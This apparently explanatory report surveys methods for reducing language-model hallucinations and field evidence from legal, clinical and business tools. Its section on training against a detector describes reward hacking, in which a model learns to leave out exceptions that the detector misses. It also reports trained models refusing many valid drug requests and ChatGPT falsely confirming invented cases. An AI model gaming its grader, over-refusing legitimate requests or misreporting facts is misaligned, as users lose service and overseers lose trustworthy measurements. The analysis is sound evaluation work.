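Voting, verifiers and judges all act on an answer after a model has written it. Developers can also try to make the model write fewer false statements by changing its instructions or training it further. In some experiments, a short addition to a prompt cut errors by more than half, and training on a few hundred examples nearly eliminated one kind of error. But some of these methods also make the model give fewer correct answers, and an improvement on one model or task often doesn't occur on another.

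### False details in the question

A user's question can contain a mistake that the model accepts and builds on. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable…* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. One invented term was "renal stormblood rebound echo" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). Six models answered under three conditions: with default settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and with a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. The researchers counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

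The models accepted the invented detail in 66% of cases by default and in 44% with the cautionary prompt. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because a model at zero temperature gives its most likely reply, which in most of these cases accepted the detail.

These are failure rates for trick questions, so they are far higher than the rates in ordinary use. If one clinical question in 200 mentioned something that doesn't exist, a model with a 44% rate would make this mistake on about 0.2% of all questions. The experiment also doesn't show how often the prompt makes a model doubt a real but rare test. Every case contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted everything would have had a perfect score.

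The researchers later ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). By default, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, which was worse than GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, well below GPT-4o's 23% with the prompt. Because the prompt reversed the models' ranking, a developer who changes models has to test the prompt again.

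The insurer would face the same problem if a customer wrote, "Clause 14B waives my excess, so how much will I receive?" and the policy had no clause 14B. A prompt could tell the model to check that the clause exists. A program that searches the policy for "14B" would be more reliable, although it wouldn't detect that a customer had misunderstood a real clause.

### Revising a prompt for clinical notes

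*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which GPT-4 turned transcripts of consultations into doctors' notes. The experiments used 25 transcripts each and mostly varied the prompt or the steps the model followed. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked anything the transcript didn't support as a hallucination. They also marked relevant statements that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

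Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. That is about one major hallucination for every five of the 450 notes, which sounds much less safe than 1.47%. Omissions were more common but less often serious.

The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
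|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Same structure, revised rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Extract a list of facts, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 11 | Fixed output format, revised rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". For experiment 8, the researchers dropped that warning and added more practical rules, such as recording symptoms the patient did not have, preserving quantities, and writing "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes helped. The drop from four major hallucinations to one could also be luck. If two equally good prompts produced five errors between them, a split at least as uneven as 4–1 would occur more than a third of the time. The drop in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better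 evidence of an improvement.

In Experiment 5, a sensible-sounding change made the notes worse. The model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those facts. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and omissions roughly doubled. The facts may have lost their meaning without the surrounding conversation, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Dividing a task among several model calls can reduce hallucination. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) compared a single model with a system that split stroke-treatment decisions this way. The mean hallucination rate was 33.6% for the single model and 20.6% for the divided system, which also made fewer omissions. Developers can't assume in advance whether an extra step will do harm.

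Asgari and colleagues compare the model's major errors with all of the doctors' errors, so it is misleading to conclude, as they do, that the model with their best prompts made fewer errors than doctors do.

The doctors' figures of one error and four omissions per note come from an earlier paper with different reviewers. If minor omissions are included, the notes in experiment 8 left out about 3.4 statements per note, not far below the doctors' four, and those in experiment 11 left out about 2.2. The researchers also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used the original prompts.

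Choosing the best of 18 experiments on samples this small also overstates its performance, since part of its advantage is luck. A test on consultations from another clinic would correct for that, but such tests are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which only two used data from outside institutions or populations. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47%, the same as the figure from Asgari and colleagues, to 61.6%.

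### Chain-of-Verification

Some methods have a model check its own draft. The best known is Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might include Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft, so that it can't simply repeat what it wrote before. Here it would answer "Chicago".
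4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version without her name.

The method relies on a model being more accurate on individual checking questions than in its first answer. In the experiment, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B put in such lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly.

On one set of list questions, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the correct names, though the Meta researchers called it relatively small. The lists became much shorter, but 64% of the remaining names were still wrong, compared with 83% before.

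Chain-of-Verification can't correct a misconception that the model repeats when asked directly. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) tested a related method, in which a model criticises and revises its own reasoning, and found only marginal improvements, at least for smaller models without built-in reasoning. Chain-of-Verification has one advantage over that method, because it hides the draft from the model during the checks.

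### Why gains often fail to carry over

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, Jerge and Evans (2025) compared six such methods across several models and tasks to test how well they work beyond the conditions in which their inventors tried them. The methods included self-consistency, debate between several copies of a model, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They did not include Chain-of-Verification.

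Each of the six methods lowered accuracy on at least one test. All six helped on average on two tests, one of school mathematics and one of merging documents. Jerge and Evans report that on each of the other tests, at least one method made at least one model worse. Methods that substantially improved weaker models often had no effect on stronger ones. Earlier papers used such varied models and tests that these failures were easy to miss.

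Simple arithmetic shows how a method can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose it corrects a share $g$ of wrong answers but spoils a share $h$ of right ones. For a model with accuracy $a$, the change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)g - ah$$

If $g$ is 30% and $h$ is 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points, because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The method stops helping when the starting accuracy reaches about 86%. In practice, $g$ and $h$ also change with the model, and $g$ may well shrink as models improve, since the remaining errors tend to be harder to correct.

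GPT-5's large improvement with a cautionary prompt doesn't contradict this, because its default failure rate on the planted details was 65%, which left much room to improve. The insurer needs to know how many errors of the relevant kind its chosen model still makes, and a published gain on an older model is a poor guide to that.

### Training on questions that provoke false answers

"Adversarial training" can refer to different procedures. Developers may train a model on questions that provoke false answers, train it to produce answers that a detector accepts, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards and penalizes the model's answers, to discourage false claims and encourage abstention.

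*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tried training on questions that provoke false answers. The requests treated two names for one drug as different drugs, much like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests and wrote false information.

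When the researchers changed the prompt to both allow refusal and remind the model to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the correct reason. GPT-4o-mini refused only 62%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, and tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training examples.

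| Model | Illogical requests refused, before training | Refused after training | Refused with the correct reason, after training | Valid requests answered, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% | 15 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% | 12 of 20 |

The last column is worrying because a model that turns away a quarter or more of valid requests has lost much of its yield. Chen and colleagues instead describe the result as a balance between safety and usefulness, and point out that the models explained their refusals and scored almost as well as before on ten general and medical tests. With only 20 requests, the true share answered could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89% for GPT-4o-mini and from 39% to 78% for Llama.

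Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them illogical. At these rates, GPT-4o-mini would give 44 false answers before training and none after it, but the trained model would also refuse about 240 valid requests. The untrained model would refuse some valid requests too, but fewer. Training is therefore worthwhile only if a false answer does several times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, or if a pharmacist can handle the refused requests with little effort.

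The models also learned to refuse similar requests about new subjects: performers, writers with pen names, and places with two names. But all of these requests used the same trick of giving one thing two names. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would notice an invented laboratory test, which requires recognising that something doesn't exist. The insurer's training examples should therefore cover many kinds of mistaken question, and the test set should include some kinds left out of training, along with plenty of valid questions that look similar.

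### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can instead teach a model when to answer, by reversing the incentive to guess that ordinary tests create. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, answering improves the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is the same rule as for accepting retries.

Suppose the insurer's model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 600 questions, 60% on each of another 200 and 20% on each of the last 200, and that training makes it follow the rule perfectly without changing these probabilities.

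| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Failure rate per delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 270 | 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 690 | 110 | 200 | 14% |
| 4 | 570 | 30 | 400 | 5% |

The first increase in the penalty is a good trade, removing 160 wrong answers and only 40 right ones. The second removes 80 wrong answers but also 120 right ones. If a developer published only the last column, readers would not see that difference.

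OpenAI's two small models show the same kind of trade-off on SimpleQA, but they differ in many ways, so the trade-off can't be attributed to any one change in training.

Real models can't follow the rule perfectly, because they misjudge their own chances of being right. A model that is 95% confident in a common misconception will keep stating it at any penalty below 19. If the penalty is very high, the model may learn to abstain on nearly everything, because that earns more reward than trying to tell good answers from bad. The reward also requires a way to identify wrong answers. A developer can use questions with known answers, but those may differ from the questions customers ask, and for open-ended prose the grader is usually another model.

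### Training against a detector

When a detector model supplies the reward, training can teach the answering model to score well instead of being truthful. The model writes answers, the detector scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. True answers usually score well, but so do the kinds of false answers that the detector misses. Researchers call exploiting these gaps reward hacking.

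Suppose 10% of the insurer's answers are wrong. In 8% of answers the model states a wrong amount, and the detector catches 95% of these errors. In the other 2% it leaves out an exception to the cover, and the detector catches only 20% of these. Training then eliminates the wrong amounts, but the model also learns to write simpler answers, and missing exceptions rise from 2% to 6% of answers.

| | Before training | After training |
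|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong answers that the detector catches, as a share of all answers | 8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers that the detector accepts, as a share of all answers | 2% | 4.8% |
| Detector's false acceptance rate | 20% | 80% |

The model has improved, although by less than the detector measured. But if the insurer also uses this detector to filter answers before delivery, customers now receive more than twice as many wrong answers as before. The numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that the detector miss some kinds of errors more often than others, as the LLM judges did in tests against human labels.

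Developers can reduce the risk by alternating between training the model and retraining the detector on the model's new mistakes, which people have to label. They also need a check that plays no part in the training. A fall in the failure rate is evidence of improvement only if it also appears when human reviewers, or a verifier with different weaknesses, check the answers. Prompts that a developer has revised many times against one judge need the same kind of check.

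### Training parts of a model to err differently

Another approach tries to build the benefit of a diverse panel into a single model. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, introduced a method called ND-LoRA. It passes each question through several parallel streams, which share one model but have their own small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters. The system then combines the streams' internal results into one answer. During training, a penalty discourages the streams from representing the text in the same way:

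$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{BT}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next word, the second measures how much the streams duplicate one another, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two.

As with effective votes, an extra stream helps less when the streams' errors are more correlated. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also show that if the correlation rises with the number of streams, using too many can make the model less reliable than using a moderate number.

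They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and report that it reduced hallucinations by 14.6% on average and by up to 25.6%, but these percentages are relative increases in test scores. The largest increase was on a test in which the model must judge whether a summary contains a hallucination. The score rose from about 40% to 50%, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to 50%, a reduction of about 17%. If half of the summaries do contain hallucinations, tossing a coin would also score 50%.

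The averages also use the best number of streams for each test, which a developer would have to find first. With four streams on every test, the average gain was 12.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best of the three other methods tested. The model took only about 10% longer to answer. A panel of four separate models would cost roughly four times as much as one.

It is less clear that diversity explains the gain. When Chakrabarti and Balachundhar made the streams more alike by copying parts of one into another, scores fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the copying may have done other damage. The version with the most diverse streams gained 4.9%, but the most successful version was less diverse and changed only the model's attention layers, which relate words to one another.

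ND-LoRA made almost no difference on tests of factual recall. A single stream did best on three of the four, as expected from a method that adds no knowledge. ND-LoRA might help a model stay closer to a policy in its prompt, but it wouldn't supply a birthday the model doesn't know. The results don't show whether a much larger model would benefit, and the comparison by Jerge and Evans gives some reason to expect a smaller gain.

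## Studies of tools in use in law, medicine and business

Experiments usually test tools on questions that researchers have chosen and tidied up. In daily use, people leave out important facts and decide for themselves whether to check an answer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal tests measure an upper limit on performance, because an expert has already picked out the relevant facts. People without a lawyer have nobody to do this for them, and about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one such person. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which models assumed missing facts without saying so and answered 41% of the time. Records from courts, clinics and companies show how tools perform under these conditions, and whether the people responsible for checking answers did so.

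Such records are weak evidence of a failure rate because people count the errors they notice but seldom the total number of uses. Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives 50,000 answers in a month and 25 customers complain about a wrong one, or one complaint for every 2,000 answers. Staff then check 400 answers picked at random and find 8 wrong, which is 2% and implies about 1,000 wrong answers that month. Only about one wrong answer in 40 led to a complaint. The complaints are useful for showing which errors upset customers, but only the random sample gives a failure rate.

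### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University, is the best-known test of commercial legal tools. It falls between an experiment and a field study, because the products were real but the researchers wrote or selected the questions. They registered their plan in advance, then put 202 legal questions to research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search the companies' own legal databases before answering. Some questions asked about the law of a particular place or time, and some contained a false premise. People graded the answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or "misgrounded" (citing a source that didn't support it). They counted refusals and answers without supporting sources as incomplete.

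The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Right and supported | Incomplete | Wrong or misgrounded | Wrong or misgrounded, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 62% | about 17% | about 46% |
| GPT-4, without search | 49% | 8% | 43% | about 47% |

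Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than 40% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were wrong or misgrounded, about the same share as for GPT-4 without retrieval. The widely quoted range of 17% to 33% for hallucination rates misleadingly makes Ask Practical Law AI look as reliable as Lexis+ AI.

Both companies objected to the study. Its first version, in 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides rather than court decisions. Thomson Reuters replied that this was the wrong tool for many of the questions and gave the researchers access to Westlaw's assistant, which turned out to have the highest hallucination rate of the three. The company also reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which were based on how customers use the product. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations"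 and said this promise applied only to the links, not to every statement in an answer.

The objection about the choice of questions is fair. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard ones, so their figures are not failure rates for everyday legal work. But 90% accuracy still leaves one answer in ten that a lawyer can't rely on, and a link to a real case is little help if the case doesn't support the answer.

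The figures also describe software from 2024, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the range as the rate for such tools. A more recent case is evidence that the problem persists, but not of how common it is. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the appeals court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

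### Fabricated cases in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, in effect using the model to judge its own answer. ChatGPT replied that the decision was real and that he could find it in Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown that the decision was invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth.

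Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such cases. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list covers decisions in which generative AI produced hallucinated material, typically fake citations, and does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States. A separate British list, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases later that month.

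Charlotin's list grew from 149 cases on June 9, 2025, to 690 on December 16, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). That is an average of just under three a day. By December, Charlotin was finding five or six a day, Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The pace then levelled off. The list had 1,545 cases on June 4, 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and it grew by about five a day in both the six months before that date and the four months after it. Misuse may still be growing, since courts may write about fake citations less often now that they are familiar, and one person can add only so many cases a day.

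Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that such numbers are tiny compared with all US litigation. At the recent pace, the list gains about 1,250 US decisions a year, or roughly one for every 16,000 civil cases filed in state courts. But most of those cases may not have involved AI, and courts don't catch every fabrication, so the list is compatible with very different rates of fabrication in AI-assisted cases. If people used AI in 5% of cases and courts noticed a tenth of the fabrications, about 1.25% of AI-assisted cases would contain one. If both figures were 50%, the rate would be 0.025%, one-fiftieth as high.

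The list can't rank tools either. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers and found that only 117 named a tool. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may reflect its popularity more than its error rate.

An exam study can supply the missing total. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three older models write 189 answers to bar exam questions. A law graduate checked every law and earlier court decision the answers mentioned, and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of court decisions were false. These averages mostly reflect OpenAI's o3, which made 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones.

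Giving the models the relevant statutes reduced the share of false citations from 31% to 23% for o3, from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus, and only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. Without any help, GPT-4o had the lowest share of false citations, but it cited only about five laws or decisions per answer, compared with 32 for o3. Experts also rated its answers the worst, giving them an average of 16 points out of 100, compared with 30 for o3.

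### Checks that people skipped

A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes or use an automated checker. Charlotin offers one with three free documents a month, according to TinyApps. The court records contain several reasons why the availability of these checks didn't prevent the errors.

A second lawyer is a weak safeguard if the document arrives too late to read. In a Delaware case, three lawyers signed or submitted a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer told the judge that he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

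Policies and training don't guarantee that lawyers will check AI output either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a firm that had a written policy on AI use and had trained over 200 of its staff. The lawyer who headed its AI subcommittee still filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. When he learned of this, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks and kept his inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

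Other lawyers made matters worse after someone found the error. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. The resulting penalties and fees totaled about $110,000, the most in any US entry that involves a lawyer. The median is $3,000 among the 158 entries that record more than a dollar. In Colorado, a lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, didn't tell the court and then blamed an intern.

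These examples show how checks fail, but not how often they succeed. Charlotin lists only invented cases that a judge has written about, so those a lawyer removes before filing never appear. The list is therefore not evidence that lawyers rarely check. The records do show that people with access to a reliable verifier don't always use it. The insurer could make the check automatic by having its software block any answer that cites a clause absent from the customer's policy.

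### Real citations that don't support the claim

A lookup would have been enough in *Mata*, but not for the lawyer who removed the quotation marks, because the cases he cited were real. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of legal AI should therefore examine whether the law supports each claim, not just whether the cited source exists. They call this relationship "warrant" and write it as

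$$W(c, a, k)$$

Here $c$ is a claim that could affect what someone does, $a$ is the authority cited for it, and $k$ is the context, such as the place, the date and the stage of the case. The claim is warranted if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in this context, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it.

In the paper's main example, a user has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A system answers yes and cites a rule that sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but the next part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer is wrong for this user, yet it could pass three common checks: whether the citation is genuine, whether it is on the right subject, and whether the rule contains the words "30 days". If the opponent had been a private company,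 the same answer would have been a reasonable starting point.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which an answer can fail. The examples and checks in the table are illustrations.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | An invented decision, as in *Mata* | A database lookup |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A decision about flood damage cited for a rule on theft | Reading the source |
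| The source has less authority than claimed | A dissenting opinion presented as the court's ruling | Identifying who wrote the passage |
| The source applies somewhere else | Texas law in an answer about Ohio | Comparing the jurisdictions |
| The source is out of date | A standard that a higher court has rejected | A service that tracks later decisions |
| The rule is for another stage of the case | A rule about trials applied to an appeal | Knowing what stage the case has reached |
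| The answer accepts a false premise | Confirming a deadline that the user got wrong | Checking the question as well as the answer |
| The answer is too confident | Firm advice when an important fact is missing | Asking the user for the fact |

Software can perform the first check almost perfectly. Several of the others require facts about the user's situation that aren't in any database, and a panel of models given the same incomplete question can all make the same wrong assumption. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled the decision behind it in 2022.

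To see whether people could apply their labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six difficult questions and three answers to each. One answer applied the usual rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the source supported and asked for missing facts. They then labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. They had given every usual-rule answer a real source on the right subject, so those citations were certain to pass a check for existence. The exercise shows that the labels can distinguish a real citation from a supported claim, but it doesn't measure how often real tools cite real sources that fail to support their claims.

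The 30-day answer is false, and it makes no difference to the person appealing whether the model invented the rule or chose the wrong one. It therefore counts as a hallucination here, though one could object that this stretches the term to cover ordinary bad legal advice. The mistake in this example is on the safe side, since the user would file early. If the numbers were reversed, the user could lose the right to appeal.

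Cost is a more serious difficulty, because Taranukhin and Shwartz want a legally trained reviewer to check the list of claims in each answer and an expert to confirm a judge model's verdict on high-risk ones. Their reason is that judges share the weaknesses of the tools they assess. PARCEL gives some support for that caution, since its judges accepted unaddressed claims far more often than contradicted ones. A strict reviewer can also reject legitimate inferences. Refusing to answer would avoid all these errors, but Taranukhin and Shwartz count a refusal as a failure when the system could safely have given part of the answer, much as a low yield counts against a filter.

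### AI notes in clinics

In medicine, the most common tools of this kind are AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. This makes the doctor the verifier, so the failure rate of the signed notes depends on how many errors the doctor misses.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months, the doctors used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used a rival product called Nabla, or worked as usual. Doctors used the scribes in about 15,000 visits. Those with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The doctors' average rating of how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies was close to "occasionally". They reported one case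 of mild harm to a patient.

This evidence comes from real consultations but, like the court records, it includes only errors that someone noticed. The errors a doctor notices are the least likely to remain in the signed note. "Occasionally" also can't be converted into a rate. Measuring the remaining errors would require comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

A simulation gives some idea of how many errors doctors miss. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

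Doctors may be less careful in a simulation than they are with real patients. A doctor who reached a note's conclusions herself during the visit may also catch mistakes that she would overlook in a message to a stranger. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rarer.

The safety of an AI scribe depends partly on how many of its errors doctors catch. The clinical-note experiments by Asgari and colleagues found about one major hallucination for every five notes. If each was in a different note and doctors missed two-thirds of them, roughly one signed note in eight would still contain one. If doctors missed only a tenth, it would be roughly one in 54. Checking also takes up some of the time the scribe saves, and a saving of 9.5% leaves little time for a second careful reading.

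### Checks in business systems

Businesses often use models to turn documents into database records, which makes some errors easier to check. In November 2026, *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, from the software developer news site InfoQ, reported a test of six reliability layers, each meant to make the output more trustworthy. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover lost accuracy. Checks by ordinary software worked better than paid models. The first step, in which a model extracts information from the text, limited how many records the system could deliver. InfoQ advises companies to replace text generation with lookups where possible and to improve extraction before adding more checks.

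An example shows the difference between withholding wrong records and correcting them. Suppose a company has 1,000 reports, each describing one side effect of a drug. The model extracts a record from each of 700 reports, and 70 of those records are wrong, 50 of them because the model wrote the wrong code for the drug. The company could add a filter that withholds 60 wrong records and 80 right ones. It could instead have the model copy the drug's name from the report and let software look up the code, which would correct all 50 wrong codes.

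| | Records delivered | Right | Wrong | Failure rate per delivered record | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction alone | 700 | 630 | 70 | 10% | 70% |
| With the filter | 560 | 550 | 10 | 1.8% | 56% |
| With the lookup | 700 | 680 | 20 | 2.9% | 70% |

The filter has the lower failure rate, but the lookup produces 130 more correct records and leaves staff far less manual work. Neither helps with the 300 reports from which the model extracted nothing.

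InfoQ's test probably used similar material. InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground*, a series of projects from an engineering course, includes one on extracting adverse drug events, the harm that medicines cause. A result from one such project may not apply elsewhere. In Liu's experiments, agreement among different models corrected answers because the right answer was often among the candidates and a vote could select it. Voting can't help if every attempt overlooks the same sentence in a report. Lookups also help only where a reliable table already exists, as for drug codes, so they can't settle questions like whether the drug caused the symptom.

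Other work on drug safety supports the emphasis on extraction. Katz (2026) tested systems that had to find adverse drug events in clinical notes and mark the exact words. Their average end-to-end F1 score was 0.455, even though the scoring accepted partly overlapping passages and every note contained at least one event. If precision and recall were equal, the systems missed more than half of the events, and more than half of what they reported was wrong. The hardest step was relation extraction, which is matching drugs to their effects.

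DIA Global Forum's *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, an industry assessment, reports far better results on published medical articles: a commercial model identified reportable adverse events with 100% accuracy and summarised 84 of 89 full articles correctly. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because deciding whether an article mentions an adverse event is easier than marking every event and linking it to a drug, and published articles are tidier than clinical notes. The sample was also small, so although the measured error rate for summaries was 5.6%, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. Even a perfect score on 89 articles would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4%.

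The choice of check matters as much as the number of checks. Microsoft engineers built a prototype that summarized an industrial site's shift logs for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Every summary was valid JSON, a standard data format, so all of them would have passed a format check. None met the "data contract", the list of sections needed by the people and programs using the summaries. Readers had found the early summaries plausible, so a quick look by a person was no better than the format check. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) recommends using ordinary software for the facts it can extract and a model only for the rest.

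The delivery company DoorDash has described how it checks replies from the support chatbot its drivers use. The chatbot searches help articles and drafts a reply. A program that needs little computing power compares the draft with the articles, and if the two are not similar enough, an LLM judge examines the draft more closely. In 2024 DoorDash reported that these checks had reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%.

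Those reductions are impressive, but they don't determine the failure rate, the yield or the amount of work left for people. Suppose a check withholds 90% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, and people handle everything it withholds. The table shows the outcome for 10,000 drafts.

| Wrong drafts before checking | Wrong replies delivered | Failure rate per delivered reply | Yield | Drafts sent to people | Share of those that were right |
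|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 100 | 1.2% | 82% | 1,800 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 10 | 0.11% | 89% | 1,080 | 92% |

A company could advertise a 90% reduction in both cases. But in the better system, reviewers would spend most of their time on replies with nothing wrong and might start approving everything. DoorDash also had to keep its checks fast enough for a live conversation. It first tried a more sophisticated checker but abandoned it because it was too slow and used too many tokens.

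## How a tolerable failure rate is calculated and demonstrated

Whether a 90% reduction in wrong replies is enough depends on how much harm the remaining ones do. A developer can use an estimate of that harm to set a rule for when a system should answer, and then test whether the system meets the resulting target. Testing is harder than setting the rule because showing that errors are rare can require thousands of correctly graded answers.

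### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer brings a benefit $B$, a wrong answer does harm $C$, and abstaining counts as zero. By the same reasoning as for accepting retries, the system should give an answer with probability $p$ of being right only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Say the insurer has an internal tool that suggests which section of a policy a clerk should read. A right suggestion saves four minutes and a wrong one wastes two. The tool should therefore make a suggestion whenever its probability of being right is above $2/(4+2)$, or one third, even if the suggestion is more likely wrong than right.

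The insurer's chatbot also tells customers whether their policy covers a loss. If it abstains, a member of staff answers at a cost of £5. A right answer saves that £5, and a wrong one costs £495 on average, including the harm to the customer, so the threshold is $495/500$, or 99%. The two thresholds would differ even if the same model ran both tools. The calculation covers only harms that someone can price, and legal duties may rule out some errors however much money they would save.

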